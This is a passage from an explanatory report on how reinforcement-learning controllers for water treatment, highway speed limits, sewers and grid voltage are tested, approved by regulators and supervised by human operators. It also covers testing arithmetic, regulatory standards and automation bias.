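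RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* offers some evidence on the membranes. It charts permeability, a measure of how easily water passes through a membrane, on two filter lines. The line run by the company's controller went from 11 units below the comparison line to 32 above it in ten months, which the company counts as a 25% increase. Extending the membranes' life by one year would save the town about $300,000. But according to the chart's caption, an "ISL agent", apparently a controller from the project's engineering firm, was active on the comparison line until September. So for much of that time the chart compares two automated controllers, and it doesn't show how either performed against ordinary operation.

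RL Core has since moved into wastewater and reports a 47% cut in the chemicals EPCOR uses in its scrubbers. RL Core's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* describes similar equipment, which removes hydrogen sulphide to control odour. In *From Research to Reality*, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where both Whites are fellows, counts three plants in Alberta and British Columbia that use the technology.

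In June 2026 RLCore, as the company now spells its name, launched RLTune, a product that keeps learning from the live plant. Operators can override it at any time and can grant it more autonomy "as trust increases". It starts from a year or two of past data in what the company calls a warm-up phase, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Ganesh Rao, the chief executive, told the magazine that operators stay in control partly because they have information the software lacks, such as that a football game will raise demand. The software doesn't learn directly from their overrides, so correcting a mistake doesn't by itself keep the software from repeating it.

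### Testing a controller that keeps changing

If an agency freezes a policy, that policy may fit the river less well each month, but if the policy keeps learning, its test results soon apply only to an earlier version. In the December experiment, the learning network updated its weights about 60,000 times in a week.

If Liu's winter policy stopped learning in January, it might still add no coagulant when the spring thaw fills the river with silt. A policy that kept learning could recover, but it would have to find the right dose partly by trying wrong ones on water that people will drink.

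Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a system should keep learning after deployment if it still receives a reliable reward signal and its environment is too complex to master in advance. Equipment wears out, seasons change, owners revise their goals, and the controller's own actions alter the conditions it faces next. They acknowledge the counterargument that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release, but reply that a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks.

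That reply is weaker for a public utility than for the companies in their examples. Cursor, which makes a code-completion tool, updates its model every two hours or so and learns within moments whether a programmer accepted a suggestion. A bad suggestion does very little harm. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, tested its learning system by alternating it with the old one, and its engineers still found that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". In water treatment, a lower dose saves money immediately, but damage to a filter can take months to appear, so a policy can learn to favor lower doses long before the damage shows up in its data. Behdin and colleagues themselves warn that a failing sensor can corrupt the learning signal. An agency that has to answer for the water also often wants people to decide when the policy changes.

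Their practical advice to monitor a learning controller continuously and keep a fallback policy ready is sounder. An agency can also test the parts that do not change. If a dose must stay within a range and can move only so far in one step, engineers can verify those limits once, and the limits will hold however the weights change. Safety depends more on these limits when a policy can change more after testing.

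### How a new version reaches the signs in Nashville

Zhang and colleagues describe a release process that keeps learning and live control apart. Vanderbilt runs three of the software's five environments: one for development, one for testing and a mirror of the live system. TDOT has the other two, a demonstration version and the live system. By December 2024, 16 releases had passed through the process, including refinements to the speed-limit algorithm, new functions and new data feeds. This system changes too, but only when engineers decide to update it.

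| Stage | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 7 simulated miles, 8 signs | A reward that teaches bad habits | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Simulated test on 17 miles, 34 signs | Failure with more signs, other bottlenecks or different driver compliance | Faulty sensors and real drivers' behaviour |
| Open-loop run on live data | Bad handling of real readings, erratic limits, slow detection of queues | Drivers' reactions to the limits |
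| Pre-release test, about a month | Software faults and odd behaviour in the new version | Conditions that did not occur that month |
| Acceptance test with TDOT's control software | Incompatible messages and wrong system responses | Anything not on the checklist |
| Live operation, with a mirror | Disruptions and effects on real traffic | Nothing beforehand: drivers meet the fault first |

The simulated test was stricter than a rerun of the training, but the simulator still differed from the road in the timing of its data. The 2024 conference paper *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* notes that live sensor data arrived every 30 seconds, a shorter interval than the engineers had assumed in training.

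The open-loop run lasted from at least 1 January to 8 March 2024. The engineers fed the policy live readings, examined the limits it would have posted, and adjusted the mask and safety guards until they were satisfied. The run also supplied part of the evidence that the policy reacts to unexpected congestion in less than a minute. Open-loop data can fairly be used for this because a crash causes a queue whatever limit the policy would have posted, but all the data from this run came from winter traffic.

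The month of pre-release testing is also open-loop, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can catch. If a fault appears at random, once every m days on average, a test lasting T days misses it with probability

e^(−T/m)

A 30-day test will miss a fault that appears on average once every ten days about 5% of the time. If the fault needs conditions that occur on average once a year, such as an ice storm, the test will miss it about 92% of the time. Running the test for longer helps, as does replaying data from past storms.

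No stage before launch shows how drivers respond to the limits. Each test was more realistic than the last, but Zhang and colleagues report that the policy then took over all 67 signs on the same day, rather than starting with a few signs or one direction of travel. Drayton Valley's small plant let researchers watch real water respond to a policy's doses before the policy controlled the town's supply. A highway has no equivalent, although an agency could start with a short stretch.

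### Learning in one place and acting in another

Some systems update their policies regularly without learning directly on the equipment. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) sets out a design for 14 gates between a fjord and the sea on Denmark's west coast. The researchers ruled out training on the real gates because bad decisions there would have real consequences. Instead, they periodically retrain the strategy during operation in a digital twin, a simulation of the water levels that incorporates weather forecasts and rising seas. This works only as well as the simulation does, and Drayton Valley has no comparable simulation.

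A water plant could instead let a copy of its policy learn from live data, freeze the copy, test it and then release it, much as Nashville does with new software. The copy's data would include the effects of the live policy's doses but not of its own, so it would learn less than a controller that sets the doses itself. Timing is a harder problem, because melting snow changes the river within weeks in spring, and a version trained on the start of the thaw could spend most of the thaw in a month-long test.

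The plant could keep a tested version of the controller for each season and switch between them. Coblin and colleagues considered a similar idea, using records from the same month of an earlier year to represent the month ahead, but cautioned that sensors drift and plants change, so one July may not resemble the next. A shorter test on recent data would reflect current river conditions better but catch fewer rare faults, so the plant would have to rely more on the fixed dose limits to protect against them.

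## How agencies approve a controller

The tests in Nashville and Drayton Valley were largely the developers' own. A public agency usually also has to satisfy rules that other bodies wrote, such as conditions on federal money, grid reliability standards, drinking-water standards or a court order. Most of these rules assume fixed software and human staff. An agency could therefore comply by setting appropriate limits, alarms, staffing and permitted results for the controller, even if nobody outside the development team examined the controller's learned policy.

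### Traffic: rules for the sign and for the purchase

The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* governs what drivers see. Its step-down rule applies in the same way whether the Nashville policy or a technician sets the speed limits. An inspector could check compliance from the signs, without knowing how the software chose the limits.

A separate federal rule, part 940 of Title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs how agencies plan and buy traffic technology. eCFR's *Intelligent Transportation System Architecture and Standards* still listed it in July 2026. According to FHWA's *ITS Architecture Implementation Program*, every intelligent transportation system that uses federal highway trust funds must have a systems engineering analysis on a scale that suits the project. The agency must define its requirements, compare alternative technologies, assign responsibilities, and identify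 applicable standards and testing procedures. According to FHWA guidance, the rule requires only seven such items. The rule sets no minimum performance and prescribes no particular test.

The guidance also exempts upgrades to existing signals, signal-timing studies and routine operations. The rule covers buying an adaptive system with federal money, but an agency that already owned the hardware could plausibly treat a newly trained policy as an upgrade and install it without a new analysis.

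In 2012, FHWA published *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, a set of sample paperwork to help agencies prepare the analysis. It notes that over the previous two decades agencies had switched off a significant number of adaptive systems well before the end of their useful lives. An agency works through a series of questions and adapts the sample answers. The National Operations Center of Excellence lists four resulting documents: a concept of operations, a set of system requirements, a verification plan and a validation plan. Verification checks that the system meets the written requirements, and validation checks that it does what the agency needed.

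Agencies have used the samples widely. FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* counts more than 100 adaptive systems in the United States since 2010 and reports that many of the purchases followed this process. *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* describes how the Illinois Department of Transportation used it to prepare a bid document for a trial corridor. But FHWA states that the samples are not a standard, specification or regulation.

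This kind of approval can catch only the problems that the agency's requirements cover. Suppose a city wanted to buy the crossroads policy that Kwesiga and colleagues trained on three traffic patterns, and required only that it reduce average delay. The policy would probably pass, even though drivers at some quiet left turns waited longer than before. If the city had also capped the wait at every turn, the verification test could have exposed the problem. To write that requirement, the city would need to suspect that a policy trained on total delay might lengthen waits at quiet turns, but it would not need to understand the network.

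### Power: standards for the network and for software changes

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them in the United States. More than 1,800 registered organisations keep evidence that they comply with over 100 standards, according to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024. The standards define what grid planners and operators must achieve, so a learned voltage controller would have to keep voltages within the same limits as any other method.

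The standards cover only the bulk power system, which excludes local distribution. They would not apply to a policy that managed voltage on the lines serving a suburb.

NERC certifies the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time, but its comments describe no equivalent certification for a learned controller. The comments focus on what AI could do for the grid, including voltage control, power-flow control and load-frequency control. NERC also suggests that AI could adjust protection settings, which determine when equipment disconnects after a fault, so that people would not have to. NERC calls this a preliminary view. It drew the list of uses from public material that included a 2016 slide presentation and "some information generated by artificial intelligence".

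NERC's cybersecurity standards come closest to governing the policy itself, because they cover changes to software. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post by a company that trains utility staff, argues that NERC did not anticipate software that learns or updates frequently when it wrote these standards. HSI reads CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, as requiring a utility to document, test, review and approve every change to an AI model. HSI also lists "Who approves and certifies AI models used in operations?" among the questions utilities should ask, which suggests that the standards do not settle it.

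A utility could meet that requirement with tested releases like Nashville's. Meeting it with a controller that learns continuously is harder. In the December experiment on water-plant data, the learning network changed its weights roughly every ten seconds. If each update counted as a change, no utility could comply. A utility might ask its auditors to approve the learning procedure and its limits once and to treat the weights as data, but the auditors would then be accepting policies that did not yet exist.

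### Water: a demonstration period for unattended plants

Drinking-water regulators have the most detailed procedure, although they wrote it for plants that run without staff on site, not for learned controllers. Ten US states and Ontario publish joint recommendations, the Ten States Standards, which set 15 conditions for unattended plants that treat river or lake water (Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board, 2012).

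The utility begins with an engineering report that lists every critical pump and treatment step, how the system will monitor each one, and which conditions will shut the plant down. Any major alarm must stop the plant automatically, and the plant may not restart itself. Staff must be able to operate all the equipment manually. A certified operator must always be on standby within reasonable reach, and one must visit at least once a day. The utility must also store enough treated water to supply the town while the plant is down.

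The utility must then run the system for six months or more with a certified operator on duty. During that period it runs challenge tests on each critical component, and its final plan must address every problem and alarm that occurred.

This demonstration goes beyond the envelope because it tests what the controller does with real water. It lasts six times as long as the month of testing that each new software version gets in Nashville, but it can still miss rare faults. By the formula for that month-long test, a six-month trial has about a 61% chance of missing a fault whose conditions occur once a year on average. A trial from July to December would miss the spring thaw. The board addresses this better in its separate policy on factory-built treatment plants, where it asks for evidence of effective treatment under all raw-water conditions, including seasonal changes.

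None of the 15 conditions requires a new demonstration after the control software changes. That was a small omission for conventional automation, which might run unchanged for years. But a controller that keeps learning would change its policy during the six-month demonstration, and a year later it would no longer be running any of the policies tested.

A learned controller at a staffed plant might never trigger the procedure, because the board encourages automation that helps operators and applies the 15 conditions only to unattended operation. The policy also did not apply at Drayton Valley, since Alberta is not a member of the board.

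The standards' legal force varies. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* describes them as a guide that each state adapts to its own laws. Although a 2022 edition has replaced the 2012 one, Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* shows the 2012 edition as an appendix to the state's health regulations as of March 2024. Justia's *Wisconsin Administrative Code* shows a binding rule that requires unattended plants treating water for acute contaminants to have alarms for failures of critical equipment, including one for a chemical feed that goes above or below its desired range. That alarm would detect when a policy moved the feed outside the range, but it would not detect bad choices within it.

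The Ten States Standards also give suppliers three ways to get a new process accepted. They can test it thoroughly in a comparable full-scale plant, run a pilot plant for long enough to show satisfactory performance, or provide a performance bond or similar arrangement that protects the owner if the process fails. Research like that on Drayton Valley's small plant would suit the pilot route. The bond is a weaker basis for public trust because it can compensate a utility for a failed purchase but does not show that the water will be safe.

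Federal money also supports the licensing of operators. According to the Environmental Finance Center Network, states had until February 2001 to set up certification programmes that met federal guidelines, or lose 20% of their allotment from the main federal fund for drinking-water projects. Operators must pass an exam to become certified, but there is no comparable national test for a controller that takes over some of their decisions.

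### South Bend: approval by results

In South Bend, Indiana, regulators agreed to let an automatic control system replace some construction. The city's combined sewers carry household sewage and stormwater in the same pipes. When heavy rain fills them, the excess flows untreated into the St. Joseph River. Before 2012, these overflows exceeded 2 billion gallons a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department, EPA and Indiana Amend Agreement*.

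The federal government and the state sued South Bend, Indiana, in December 2011. In May 2012 a court entered a consent decree, an enforceable settlement that committed the city to a large building programme. The city had already begun installing sensors in its sewers in 2008, according to StateScoop's *South Bend, Indiana, finalizes ‘smart sewer’ plan after 5 years of retooling*. The system grew to 165 sensors and software agents that manage 13 gates and valves (WaterWorld, *South Bend’s smart sewer will save $400M in consent decree plan*, 2021).

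The gates make better use of the city's existing pipes. One planned gate will hold water back in a large trunk sewer during a storm, so the pipe acts as a storage tank. Another will restrict flow from the north side of the river, where a new tank will have room for it, leaving space in the main sewer for districts further downstream.

In August 2021 the parties submitted a revised agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Amended Consent Decree* (2021). It defines the "Smart Sewer System" only as a sensor network that maximises use of the sewers to store and carry stormwater. The case is therefore evidence of how regulators treat adaptive control, not learned control in particular.

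| | 2012 plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow allowed per year | 46.9 million gallons | 800,000 gallons in a typical year, excluding discharges from treatment basins |
| *E. coli* per 100 ml | 15,000 | 235 in discharges from the basins, during the recreational season |
| City's estimate of cost | $700 million or more still to spend | $276 million in 2019 dollars |

The Justice Department credits the sensors "in large part" for the cheaper plan, which the city must complete by 2038. The city still has to expand its treatment plant and build four storage facilities with a combined capacity of at least 12.6 million gallons. The saving of roughly $400 million is the difference between two cost estimates, not a measured amount. The City of South Bend (2021) puts the original plan at $713 million.

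Claims about the results so far are less consistent. UNITRACC's *City of South Bend*, a promotional case study, reports that the programme cut overflow volume by 80%, or about 1 billion gallons a year. Those figures imply an original volume of about 1.25 billion gallons a year, well below the Justice Department's figure of 2 billion. UNITRACC also reports that *E. coli* in the river fell by more than 50% on average, while StateScoop puts the reduction in local rivers at 80%.

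Regulators do not rely on any of those claims to approve the controller. After the last tank and gate are in service, the city must record rainfall, overflows and water quality for 12 months. It then checks its computer model of the sewers against those records. For each outfall, the model may predict at most one overflow fewer than the monitors recorded, so if an outfall overflowed six times, the model must predict at least five. If the model fails, the city must recalibrate it.

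Once the US Environmental Protection Agency and the state give written permission, the city runs the approved model with the rainfall and river flows of 1992, which the decree treats as a typical year. The city passes if the model predicts no more than three overflow events outside the treatment basins, totaling no more than 800,000 gallons, and no more than the permitted number of discharges from the basins. Using one fixed year keeps an unusually dry or wet year from skewing the result.

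If the city fails, it has to propose further controls. Each violation of the main requirements can cost it $1,000 a day for the first 30 days and $4,000 a day after that. The city also can't defend itself by blaming a contractor, so it would still be responsible for a fault in a supplier's software.

The monitoring programme does not test the control software separately. The city must report whether each gate performs as designed, but the regulators mainly care about what reaches the river. Their approach suits sewers because the city can measure overflows at the outfalls, and the river was receiving far more sewage before the system existed. It would suit drinking water much less well, because a town cannot wait 20 years to learn whether its water was safe. South Bend's final report is not due until the end of 2040 or 2041 (the decree gives both dates).

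A learned controller would complicate the test even in South Bend. To predict overflows correctly, the sewer model has to reproduce how the gates respond to a storm. Engineers can copy a handwritten rule into the model once. They could also run a learned policy inside the model, but the result would apply only to that version of the policy.

### Why functional safety is hard to show for a neural network

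Where a failure could injure someone, engineers use functional safety, the discipline of showing that safeguards will work when needed. They start from a hazard, such as a chemical overdose, and assign a function to prevent it, such as a switch that stops the pump above a certain flow. They then set a limit on how often that function may fail and show that the design meets it.

Engineers can trace each line of code in a handwritten rule to a requirement and work out what happens when an input is missing or wrong. A trained network has no line for "stop the pump", so they have to infer its behavior from tests.

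Testing alone cannot easily reach the targets that safety engineers want. By the same formula as before, showing with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a given period takes about three such periods of operation without one:

e^(−T/m) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3m

To show that a controller meets a target of one failure in 100 years, an agency would need about 300 years of operation without a failure. Running many copies at once shortens the wait only if they meet independent conditions. The 67 controllers in Nashville run the same network on the same highway, so a year of operating them all provides much less evidence than 67 separate years. Each retrained version also restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the change does not matter.

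On 3 December 2025, cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries raised similar concerns in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The agencies warn that a model can lose accuracy when conditions move away from its training data. Decisions that are hard to explain also make it difficult to diagnose errors and to produce an audit trail that a regulator may demand. They conclude that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

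Engineers can avoid much of the problem by using something simpler than the policy to keep the system safe. If a handwritten guard caps the dose, they can verify the guard and assume that the policy will sometimes choose badly. This is a sound reason to approve the envelope first, but the approach works only for hazards that a simple limit can prevent.

In their principles, CISA and its partners advise owners to ask first whether established technology would do the job, and to make sure that any process using AI can fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They want contracts to require each supplier to disclose AI features and to warn customers if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also say that operators should decide when to disable those features.

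The principles also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". This advice is voluntary, but the Nashville system is hard to reconcile with it. The principles count systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic as operational technology, and the Nashville policy makes more than two choices a second, too many for a person to approve each one. TDOT could argue that supervision from the control room is enough, but the principles' own examples mostly give AI a more modest role. Near the equipment, the models in these examples detect anomalies, predict failures or recommend actions to operators.

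### The European Union's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers and users of an AI system, as well as on the owner of the plant around it. Its high-risk category includes safety components used to manage road traffic and to supply water and electricity. The duties for this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

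The compliance date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation is now 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the new law clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. The delay is partly meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until those standards exist, a supplier has little detailed guidance on how to show that a learned controller meets the law.

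It is unclear which controllers will count as a "safety component". An automatic switch that stops a chemical pump clearly has a safety function. A dosing policy meant to save coagulant may not, although a bad dose could reach households. Speed limits that warn drivers about a queue fall between the two. If regulators interpret the term broadly, all three could count. If they interpret it narrowly, the law's duties could apply to a learned guard but not to a learned controller behind a handwritten guard. That would give suppliers another reason to keep their guards simple.

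This question has not arisen in any of the main deployments of learned control, because Nashville, Manchester, Cambridge, Jiangsu and Drayton Valley are all outside the EU.

### How much of the policy anyone examines

No regulator in these cases certifies the network's weights, but agencies do check the controller's behaviour as well as its operating limits. The Nashville engineers ran the original policy on live data from January 2024 until its launch on 8 March. Each new version is tested for about a month and must pass an acceptance test with TDOT's control software. Water regulators can require six months of demonstrated operation.

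The approval process has weaknesses in who does the testing and how long the results remain valid. In Nashville, the Vanderbilt team that wrote the software also ran most of the tests. Of the traffic, power and water rules described here, only the grid's cybersecurity standard appears to require new approval whenever the software changes.

One could object that regulators have never inspected how human operators make decisions either. They set an exam and license the people who pass, and those operators then choose chemical doses without getting each one approved. A learned controller that passed a hard enough exam would seem to deserve the same treatment.

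Testing a learned controller is like examining a human operator, up to a point. An exam can test just a small part of what a water operator knows because someone who understands ordinary river water can usually recognise when a flood has made it unusual, and call for help. A learned policy may give no warning when conditions become unusual. Kwesiga and colleagues trained a policy for a crossroads on a single traffic pattern, and when the traffic changed, it kept choosing greens, some of them worse than an ordinary signal's.

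An agency can examine a policy far more thoroughly than it can examine a human operator. It can quickly test a frozen policy on years of recorded storms and sensor faults, and every copy will behave like the one it tested. A contract could let the agency keep a private file of difficult cases, such as past floods, failed sensors and the first week of the thaw, and reject any new version that handled them badly. The supplier could not train the policy to pass, because it would never see the file. But the river records would reflect the doses that operators chose at the time, so the test would catch absurd choices more reliably than slightly poor ones.

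## Human operators in grid and traffic control rooms

After an agency approves a controller, the people on duty have to supervise it. In the grid projects with published details, the software mostly forecasts or suggests actions, and an operator decides what to do. On Interstate 24, staff decide on diversions and signal timing but do not approve the speed limits. Leaving a decision to a person makes it safer only if that person has time to think and an independent way to tell good advice from bad.

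### Voltage control in Jiangsu

Equipment on a power grid works properly only near its rated voltage, such as 220 kilovolts (kV). Voltage tends to sag where demand is heavy and rise where lines carry little power. Power plants can correct this by raising or lowering the voltage at their generators, but a change at one plant also shifts the voltage at substations some distance away. The plants' settings therefore have to work together, and the best combination changes during the day.

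Diao and colleagues tested their prototype on Zhangjiagang's city grid, which has 45 substations, five power plants and about 100 high-voltage lines. The policy had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times their rated value, or about 213 to 235 kV on a 220 kV line. It also had to keep every line within its capacity and cut the energy lost as heat in the lines by at least 0.5%.

Every five minutes, the company's energy management system, the software that operators use to monitor and run the grid, produced a snapshot of the network. The policy took in the voltages and the power flowing on each line, typically 300 to 500 numbers in all. In less than 20 milliseconds it returned five numbers, one voltage set-point for each power plant. During training, a simulator then calculated how the grid would respond and scored the result:

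| Result of the new set-points | Reward |
|---|---|
| A voltage or line limit is still broken | A penalty that grows with the size of the breach |
| All limits met, losses fall | 50 − 1000 × ΔP |
| All limits met, losses rise by 2% or more | −100 |
| All limits met, losses unchanged or up by less than 2% | −1 − 50 × ΔP |

Here ΔP is the change in losses as a fraction of their earlier level. A 1% cut in losses adds 60 points, and a 1% rise subtracts 1.5.

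Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, 1,019 snapshots contained a voltage outside the limits. Diao and colleagues report that the policy fixed 1,014 of them and reduced the problem in the other five. It cut losses by an average of 3.6% over all the snapshots.

The policy probably achieved this in the simulator rather than on the grid. Diao and colleagues describe their results as numerical simulations in a real-time environment, and they list coordination with human operators as one of the difficulties they met. Their separate closed-loop pilot was to switch capacitors and reactors, devices that raise or lower the voltage, in one small zone. They would probably not have needed that pilot if the prototype was already adjusting generators on its own.

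*Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), an earlier set of slides by two of the developers, shows the policy suggesting an action along with its expected effect. A step labelled "supervisor verification" comes before the action reaches the grid, but Shi and Wang don't specify whether the supervisor is a person or a program. They expected the software to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of a "power system operation ROBOT" in the long term.

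The published work had not got that far by 2025. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* describes a similar prototype in the control centre of an unnamed province in East China, with the same learning algorithm and voltage limits. A simulator checks each suggested action against the current state of the grid before anyone carries it out. When researchers tested the policy on top of the province's existing automatic voltage control, it reduced losses by about a further 1%. This figure is more useful than Jiangsu's 3.6% because it shows what the policy adds to equipment the province already has.

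The only dated operating records in the 2025 paper are from January to July 2020. The public record does not make clear how Jiangsu's direct-control pilot ended, or whether any grid company has since let a learned policy set voltages without operator approval.

### How hard was the problem?

Random guessing can come close to fixing 99.5% of voltage problems. *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which shares five authors with the Jiangsu study, tested random guessing on 10,433 snapshots from the same control centre. For each snapshot, the researchers tried random voltages at the power plants until every limit was met, giving up after 1,000 tries. They failed in 142 cases, or 1.4%.

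They then compared random guessing with trained policies. These are the results for the 1,000 snapshots they kept back for testing:

| Method | Cases not solved | Average tries per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness in its choices | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, always taking its preferred choice | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful guesses | 21 | 1 |

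The trained policies were much faster but solved slightly fewer cases. Speed would be decisive on a live grid, because every wrong guess would move real generators. But software that only makes suggestions can test its guesses in the simulator and show the operator the first one that works. Used this way, the policy needs about 11 fewer simulator runs per problem, which may matter little when a new snapshot arrives only every five minutes.

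The comparison is inexact because Diao and colleagues also wanted to reduce losses, which is harder to do by guessing, and used snapshots from a different period. But they don't give such a baseline for their own success rate. They also duplicated their snapshots and shuffled them before dividing them into training and test sets. If copies of one snapshot could land in both sets, as their description suggests, the test partly measured memorization.

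The last row of the table shows a network that Zhou and colleagues trained without rewards, by having it copy about 20,000 successful random guesses. It did as well as reinforcement learning and took less time to train. They tried this because they had noticed that their policies learned almost entirely from success. Training failed when a solved case earned nothing, but the policy learned in about 900 steps when it earned 80 points or more. Carefully designed penalties for failure made little difference.

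When they reduced each snapshot to two summary numbers and plotted them, they also found a clear boundary between the cases that no method could solve and the rest. In the unsolvable cases, changing the voltage at power plants is not enough. A control room could use that boundary as an alarm, so that an operator starts looking for another remedy immediately instead of waiting for the policy to fail.

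### Tests on New England's grid model

Shi and colleagues tested related methods in simulations of three networks of increasing size. The smallest was a standard research example with 14 buses (points where lines and equipment connect), and the next was a synthetic 200-bus network for Illinois. The largest was the regional grid operator ISO New England's own model, which the researchers simplified from about 21,000 buses to 1,200. The results were largely favourable but also showed where the methods are weaker.

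The researchers tested the effect of errors in the network model by training policies on versions in which every line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, was up to 20% too high or too low. They then ran the policies on the correct model. On the 200-bus network, the policies still fixed voltage problems, usually in one step. But when training also rewarded low losses, policies trained on faulty models wasted more energy than one trained on an accurate model. An operator would not see this from the voltages, because they would all be within their limits.

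For line outages, the researchers trained a policy on the New England model with 20 selected outages, each of one or two lines. They then tested it on ten new outages across 5,000 scenarios, and it fixed every voltage problem in one step. That is encouraging, but ten outages is a very small sample, even though the researchers chose them to be varied and difficult. The simplified model has about 3,400 branches, so there are about 3,400 possible single outages and nearly 5.8 million possible pairs.

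The policy's worst habit was doing too much. The 200-bus network has 17 transformers with tap changers, mechanical switches that adjust the voltage in steps and wear out with use. In 2,605 of 10,000 test cases, the policy moved all 17. Nothing in its reward discouraged this, so from the policy's point of training it was as good as moving one. The researchers then added a bonus for each transformer left alone:

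F = ε × N

where N is the number of transformers that did not move and ε sets the size of the bonus. As they raised ε, the policy moved fewer transformers and still controlled the voltage.

An experienced operator would probably have questioned a plan that moved all 17 transformers to correct a small voltage problem. This is a good reason to show operators a policy's suggestions long before it goes live, when their objections can still change the reward. It is a weaker reason to have them approve every action afterwards, because the policy no longer makes that mistake once the reward is right, and the next mistake may be harder to spot.

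### What grid companies use now

Most grid companies have not gone as far as these experiments. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for more than 27 million people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that forecast, up to a week ahead, how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. ERCOT is also developing a tool to detect faulty data behind unusual market prices. The current rule-based checks can miss some of these faults for more than six months.

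None of these tools changes a setting on the grid. ERCOT mentions reinforcement learning only among possible future uses, most of which are also forecasts. The one closest to control is a faster way to calculate how power plants should share the load without overloading any line. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to models that are hard to interpret, which makes engineers reluctant to trust them when reliability is crucial. Much of its data is also incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and few of its staff have been trained to build these models.

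ERCOT's list also includes the suggestion that large language models could recommend emergency actions such as load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. This suggestion deserves more caution than the others. The same paper warns that these models lack safety guardrails and are of limited reliability in critical applications. An operator with a minute or two to decide whether to black out part of a city has very little chance to check a recommendation, so in practice the model might be making the decision.

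ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) records a meeting of six system operators, from Australia, California, Denmark, Great Britain, Ireland and Texas. Most were exploring AI. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, concluded from its own experiments that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

The pressure to go further comes partly from the control room. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on how machine learning will affect grid operation. The group hoped the technology could ease data overload and the growing mental load on operators, among other problems. But a suggestion reduces that load only if checking it takes less work than making the decision unaided. Otherwise, operators will either save no effort or stop checking the suggestions.

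### Can an operator have the final say?

In a November 2024 white paper, NERC said that operators should have the final input. Whether they can depends first on how frequently the controller makes decisions. Jiangsu's policy produced five set-points every five minutes, so an operator who did nothing else could spend a minute on each. Nashville's policy makes more than two choices a second, too many for an operator to approve. The 2025 paper from East China describes future use of faster sensors for control in under a second, which would also be too fast for operator approval.

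For fast decisions, then, "final say" has to mean supervision. Nashville's operators can lower the maximum speed limit before roadworks begin, and they can step in when they see that something has gone wrong. This may be adequate for speed limits, since the system recalculates each one within 30 seconds. But stepping in protects drivers only after a bad limit has appeared, so preventing one depends mostly on the constraints that engineers build into the software. An agency that tells the public a person is in control should explain what kind of control that person has.

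Even with five minutes to review each proposal, an operator's approval may not be a meaningful check. Diao and colleagues report that their policy gave valid set-points 99.41% of the time. At one proposal every five minutes, or 288 a day, an operator would see fewer than two invalid proposals a day and would almost always be right to approve without looking. These conditions favor automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends even when there is evidence against it.

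A simulator can catch most of those bad proposals on its own, because it can calculate that a voltage would end up outside its limits. The operator is more useful for mistakes that the policy and the simulator share. Suppose a repair crew has disconnected a line but the energy management system still shows it in service. The policy chooses set-points for a network that includes the line, and the simulator tests them on that same network and finds no problem. An operator who has just spoken to the crew could see the mistake at once.

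In the *Grid Mind* demonstration, the operator would see a suggested action and its predicted effect. The prediction makes the suggestion look convincing, but both come from the same model of the grid, so the prediction gives the operator no new evidence. The screen would be more useful if it listed the assumptions that an operator might know to be wrong, such as which lines are in service and which measurements are missing or old.

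ERCOT hopes that explainable AI, a group of methods for showing why a model reached its answer, will make operators more willing to trust it. Some of these methods rank the inputs by how much they affected the result. That could show an operator which measurement to check, but not whether the measurement was false. Treating operators' trust as the goal is also risky, because an explanation that makes people accept both good and bad suggestions more readily makes the control room less safe.

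### Reliance in the Nashville control room

The evaluation of the Nashville system shows how easily operators' acceptance becomes the measure of success. Castro and Barbour write that the wider decision-support system must "know what the operator should do" and "get the operator to do it". They planned to judge the second by interviewing staff and looking for high satisfaction, a low percentage of recommendations changed and a low percentage ignored.

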